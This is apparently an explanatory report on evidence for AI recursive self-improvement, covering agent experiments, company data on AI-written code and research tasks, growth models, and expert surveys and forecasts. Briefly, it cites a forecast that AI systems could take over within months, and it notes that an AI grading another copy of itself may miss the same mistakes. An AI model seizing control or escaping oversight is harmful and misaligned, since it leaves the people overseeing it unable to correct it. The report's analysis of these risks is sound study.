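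Small failures add up in longer projects. The research institute Ai2 (2026) found in its spring tests that scientific agents often completed 60 to 70 per cent of the steps in a research task and still failed to finish it. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a ten-step project 60 per cent of the time and a fifty-step project only 8 per cent of the time.

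To find and repair mistakes, an agent must judge its own work. The computer scientist Zitong Yang, whose doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, considers this the main obstacle. Yang told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that people still choose which part of the code AI should improve, and that a system unable to tell whether its result is good may stop after one round of improvement. However, Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

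### What happened over several rounds

None of these experiments completed a self-improvement loop, because the agents' discoveries didn't improve the agents. A faster way to train GPT-2 doesn't improve the far more capable model that found it. The small models in PostTrainBench could hardly replace the agents that trained them. The tasks also limited how much improvement was possible or useful.

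| Experiment | What the agents could improve | Best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix routine | About 5% of the training process | Training about 5% shorter |
| Karpathy's nanochat | Training code for a small model | A cheaper GPT-2 |
| *PostTrainBench* | One small model on one benchmark | A perfect benchmark score |
| Wen and colleagues | Training with a weak model's judgements | A score of 1 (the agents reached 0.97) |

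A few experiments did run for several rounds on the same problem. In an online exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026), Karpathy described a second round on nanochat that cut training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, an 8 per cent reduction compared with 11 per cent in the first round. The gain shrank even though Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already found many improvements. The agent took new design features from the speedrun and also adjusted settings.

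The AI company Prime Intellect ran a larger test on a version of the speedrun in which the model, data and architecture were fixed. Over about 10,000 runs, the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods. But they struggled to think of new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. One could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

These results suggest that agents of fixed ability get diminishing returns on a fixed problem, at least once they have used up the ideas people have supplied. This is consistent with every model of self-improvement, including those that predict an explosion. The experiments did not measure whether building the improvements into an agent would increase its ability enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next ones.

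### Experiments that could measure the loop

The randomized trials that Ho and Whitfill propose could vary the number of researchers as well as their computing power, with every team working on the same problem. This would help show whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If researchers and chips start out equally important, ten times as many researchers with the same chips produce 4.3 times as much research when σ is 2, but only 1.8 times as much when σ is one half. Even a fairly small trial might detect a difference that large. But a trial with small models can't show whether the best ideas for large models require large experiments.

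Using AI agents as the researchers would make such trials cheaper and easier to repeat, since every team could start with identical members. Trammell proposes giving teams of increasing size a fixed time to work on NanoGPT, which would measure how much extra agents help. Wen and colleagues' results with nine agents suggest that this depends heavily on how the team divides the work. Better coordination tools, which Trammell would also test, could therefore make a large difference. Anthropic's agent teams are an existing example of such tools.

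METR suggests starting agents from an earlier speedrun record and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. The agents may have read about the later records during training, but starting from the latest record would reduce that problem. METR also notes that nobody has publicly run agents on this kind of task with a very large computing budget, so we don't know how quickly the gains would fall off as spending rose.

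None of these designs would measure compounding directly. An experimenter would have to let an agent improve the method for training agents, use that method to train a successor, and give the successor the same budget to improve the method again. Successive gains of 10, 12 and 14 per cent would mean the loop was getting stronger, while gains of 10, 8 and 6 per cent would mean it was fading. The experimenter would have to keep the number of chips fixed, contribute no ideas, and test each successor partly on research that is hard to score automatically. Each round would also require training a model good enough to do research, which only a few companies can afford.

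## Records from inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies already use their latest model to help build the next one, a loop that outside experimenters lack the resources to test. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much the models help. In *When AI Builds AI*, an account of a workshop on automated AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some observers think this practice shows that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of earlier software.

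### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

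The typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed.

People can do much of the work on code that AI writes. An engineer who specifies a change, rejects two of the AI's attempts and accepts the third has written none of the code but has made most of the decisions. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

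### What agents finish on their own

Success rates on whole tasks are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

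In November, a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

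Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result take 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 23 per cent of the time and the researcher does the task by hand whenever it fails, delegating saves 12 per cent of the researcher's time on average. At a 46 per cent success rate, it saves 35 per cent.

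These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have just learned which tasks suit an agent. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which suggests that the rates understate progress, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of what the agents produce.

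Anthropic's figures show a similar rise. In September it reported that the share of research work completed with only high-level supervision had grown from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The company also found that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended coding problems in May, 50 percentage points more than six months before. Another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, and it may overlook the same mistakes.

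Anthropic gives each new model the same small research exercise, which is to speed up, as much as possible, a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original program was and doesn't mean real training has become 52 times faster.

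The company also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated the model's choice above the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. But these were all cases where the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Advice of that quality helps a researcher who already suspects a mistake, but always following it could do more harm than good.

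### Spending on agents

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. In October the median was $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers reached $23,000. The median's fourfold rise in about two months agrees with Emberson's outside analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

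The agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. As recently as May, they had worked fewer hours than the human staff. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI text and code in June 2026 as in November 2025.

All of these figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds as much to them as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI's count of researchers also includes people who manage projects or build the computer systems that others use.

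### From more activity to more progress

More code leads to better AI only if people can check and test it and find something useful in the results. Suppose an engineer used to spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The engineer then does the same mix of work 1.8 times as fast. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, overall research speeds up by only about 21 per cent.

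The work that AI doesn't speed up then takes a growing share of everyone's time. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. It has responded partly with automated review, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past website failures. At OpenAI, agents seem to have removed a different bottleneck. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding support sessions for people whose experiments had gone wrong.

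Chips are harder to replace. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents may not be the main cause. In the same month, new security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59 per cent in one week, and researchers moved work on other models onto the equivalent of 85 per cent of the freed chips. This suggests that they wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed.

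AI also makes it practical to do work that would otherwise be left undone. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of the errors alone, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work. In the earlier staff survey, such extra work made up 27 per cent of what employees did with Claude's help.

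Two studies of programmers elsewhere show how the result depends on what researchers count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse. But the study doesn't show that the extra code was equally valuable, and the order gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

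Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so the extra releases may have been of little use. Ordinary software needs customers, but an AI company can use an improvement to its training code immediately. Less may therefore be lost between code and results in AI research, but nobody outside the companies has measured this.

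### How much faster is the research?

Staff estimates of their own speed-up are much higher than estimates for research as a whole. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Limiting the question to those projects excludes the extra work described above, which makes it better than asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the question, and controlled trials have found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

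In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Individuals can see a fourfold gain while the company sees less than a twofold gain, because experiments, reviews and decisions take up much of the time.

The August statement also allows a rough check on the strength of the loop. If research was no more than twice as fast after the 16-point rise in capability from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, each point increased its speed by at most about 4 per cent on average, well below the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The most recent points may have added more than the average, which would fit METR's estimate two months later that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as before.

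Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) reached the most cautious conclusion. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt reports that the company's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and its own greater investment.

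By late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was telling the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they had appeared, four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

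Both accounts may be true. In Jones's equation, research effort has to keep growing just to hold progress steady. AI could supply much of that growth, and so be a major factor in the company's progress, without lifting that progress above the old trend. AI's contribution may also have risen sharply within six weeks, but the run of releases is weak evidence of this. The four models made different trade-offs between speed and depth and were not successive steps in capability.

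### What outsiders still can't check

These records show that the loop exists and is getting stronger. AI now writes much of the code behind the next models, and several measures that a company repeated in the same way have risen quickly. This goes beyond what ordinary software tools have done, because a better compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a chip) doesn't take over a growing share of the work of designing compilers. But the records can't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because that would require knowing how much progress each company would have made with the same staff and chips but no further improvement in its AI.

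The companies also have conflicting interests in the answer. Rapid self-improvement attracts investors and recruits, but it can also attract regulators. If a safety report documented it, the company might have to adopt stricter safeguards or delay a model. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the weekend OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of faster progress and called for mandatory safety rules. Evidence that AI is accelerating research also supports that call. The companies choose which measures to publish and when, so their most trustworthy statements are those that weaken their own headline claims, such as Anthropic's admission that the eightfold rise in code overstates its productivity gain.

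Independent researchers need figures that are less flattering but easier to use:

| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI | Cunningham and colleagues could use it to estimate the strength of the loop without a survey |
| Computing power used for experiments each year | Whitfill and Wu had to assume that it was always a third of training compute |
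| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Published estimates run from 1.5-fold to tenfold |
| The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment | METR considered it the most informative |

The first figure could change quickly. If 1,000 OpenAI researchers each used $2,400 worth of agents a day for 250 working days, that would come to $600 million a year at list prices. The company spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Its budget has presumably grown since, and running agents costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, so the true share may be small, but at one doubling a month it would soon be large. OpenAI's November report compares the use of agents with the cost of human labour. The company also wants rules requiring it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

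## Surveys and forecasts of experts

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, began asking AI researchers in 2016 whether the singularity argument works. Some respondents read a short version of the argument: if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years the resulting feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. They then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

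The table compares the first round, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Answer | 2016 (232 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

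Respondents' opinions barely changed between 2016 and 2023. In both rounds, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, and about half thought it unlikely. The average probability, calculated from the midpoint of each answer's range, was 43 per cent in the first round and 44 per cent in the second.

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent. Most questions went to a random subset, so only 299 people answered this one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people worried about AI did not dominate the replies, because the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and just 10.3 per cent of respondents had a particular interest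 in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

A person can agree with the survey's argument without accepting Good's conclusion, because the loop only "could" have the stated effect, and that effect is on technology in general rather than on machine intelligence. Thorstad calls it a weakened form of the argument. Another group answered a question closer to Good's conclusion. Assuming that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Steady progress could also produce that result in thirty years, so the 10 per cent figure is the better guide to belief in an explosion.

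Views on the argument also didn't change with views on timing. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median answer on the argument stayed at "about even". Respondents may have been judging the mechanism, since the question assumes that AI does the research and can be answered without a date. Or most of them may have had no firm view and chosen the middle answer.

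Answers to another question in the 2023 survey are less favourable to a software intelligence explosion, which depends on researcher effort and progress in algorithms. Researchers estimated how much less AI progress there would have been in the past decade with half as much of each input. They thought a slower fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress most, and that less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. But many respondents answered 0 or 100 per cent, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

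These surveys came before AI agents could work on research problems for days. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold that policy view without expecting an intelligence explosion.

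### The joint assessment of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues gives the collective judgement of 22 people, including Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They conclude that AI could automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this might set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. Four of the 22 list a major AI developer as an employer: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic (Korinek is also at the University of Virginia).

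Their most confident claim is that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. They base this on the estimates of r that they used to calculate a tenfold speed-up, though they admit that the data are limited. They also think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough, though nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

They leave open the other frictions, on which they found no direct evidence: the computing power that experiments need, the supply of training data, and slow steps such as training runs.

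One of the paper's arguments uses no growth data. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or they worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a much larger or faster workforce could plausibly speed it up. This is in tension with the 2023 survey, where researcher effort ranked near the bottom. The argument is also better at showing that fewer researchers would slow progress than that more would speed it up. In the earlier example where σ is one half, ten times as many researchers did only 1.8 times as much research, while losing nine-tenths of them would cut research by 82 per cent.

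The paper has a better argument for expecting AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. The work happens mostly on computers and often has clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage, and AI companies understand their own work better than they understand other companies' work. These reasons would hold even if benchmark scores stopped rising, but they don't show when AI would take over the research.

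The 22 names add less evidence than they seem to. The paper relies largely on the studies of returns, chips and automation discussed in earlier sections, and three of its authors, Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Korinek, helped write some of them, so its agreement with those studies is not separate confirmation. The signatures of Pachocki and Clark do show that senior people with access to unpublished company data take the possibility seriously, though their employers have a stake in the answer.

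### Company researchers and academics

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers about their reasons in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

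Most still had doubts about explosive growth. Sixteen raised technical constraints, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field, which would make it hard to train a model to recognise such ideas.

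Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both views draw on experience but may also be biased. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail, but believers are more likely to join those companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics remembered decades of broken promises, but one said that people who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Knowing where a researcher works therefore helps predict their opinion, but not whether it is right. The sample was also small and far from random, since ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations.

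### Forecasts from November 2026

In November 2026, several well-known commentators moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes many of these changes to METR's report that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

In the essay "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

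The speed of that advance is a fair reason to distrust long forecasts. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and about 27 to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a new way to train a large model may take thousands of chips.

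In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejects as "totally wrong" the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work. He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His forecast therefore depends on further advances as well as wider use of existing models.

Ege Erdil, a co-author of the 2024 estimates of r for software, is more doubtful. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as "AI researchers debate what we should do next", Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His doubts are consistent with his study, in which most of the ranges for r extended below 1.

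Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who earlier defended faster-than-exponential growth against Felten, is at the other extreme. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until safety improves.

These forecasts are about different events:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
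| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | AI systems take over | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

Patel and Erdil disagree less about the next two years than their conclusions suggest. Someone could put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 20 per cent and still think 2030 is a plausible date for expert-level AI. The gap between 2030 and 2040 is harder to explain, although full automation may include physical work that Patel's forecast leaves out.

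A forecast of recursive self-improvement, such as Clark's estimate for the end of 2028, concerns who does the research rather than how fast it goes. AI systems could design all their successors and still improve more slowly each year if r were below 1.

### Which forecasts depend on trends

Most of the forecast dates come from trends, even when the argument for an explosion does not. Chan and colleagues support their timetable by extending METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which they say has doubled about every three months since 2024. They forecast that AI will complete projects of several months by mid-2028. They call such extrapolations tentative, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI could do one day's work in September 2026, seven doublings by mid-2028 would bring it to 128 working days, or about six months. At the earlier rate of one doubling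 every seven months, it would reach only eight days.

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed reasoned in the same way. One said of METR's trend, "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar." Like Kurzweil, this researcher argued from a trend, but in task length rather than computing power per dollar. Naam, who also wrote the sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), disputes these curves because they are far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's data on real work.

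Patel's argument from mathematics doesn't extend a particular curve, but it assumes that AI research will follow the pattern of another field. The forecasters who changed their dates after METR's report were all responding to the same measurement of recent progress, so their revisions are not independent pieces of evidence.

The survey question about the argument depends least on trends. If the length of tasks AI can complete stopped growing tomorrow, the mid-2028 date would have no support, but researchers would have no reason to change their answers about what would happen if AI did nearly all research.

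### How much weight opinion deserves

Experts have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In a survey described by the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. Forecasters with a closer interest in the subject have done better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the project's 2025 exercise were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

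A good record of forecasting benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast. It is much less reason to trust their forecast of whether progress will accelerate once AI does the research, because nobody has yet been able to test such forecasts. For the same reason, experts who were too cautious about programming scores may not be too cautious about an intelligence explosion.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, some people were asked which year would bring an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and their answers were 17 years away on average. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The forecast date was 2047 when the question was about every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. Experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario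 Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent.

Even a rough measurement therefore deserves more weight than opinion. A poll can't settle whether r is above 1, and most of the people polled had probably never tried to estimate it. The surveys do show that the argument is neither fringe nor a consensus among AI researchers. Insiders' judgements are more useful about things outsiders can't measure, such as how often a shortage of chips delays a promising experiment.

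Expert opinion would be more informative if surveys asked conditional questions. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Such questions separate a person's view of the mechanism from their guess about when it will start. Researchers can also check the answers if one of the conditions comes about.
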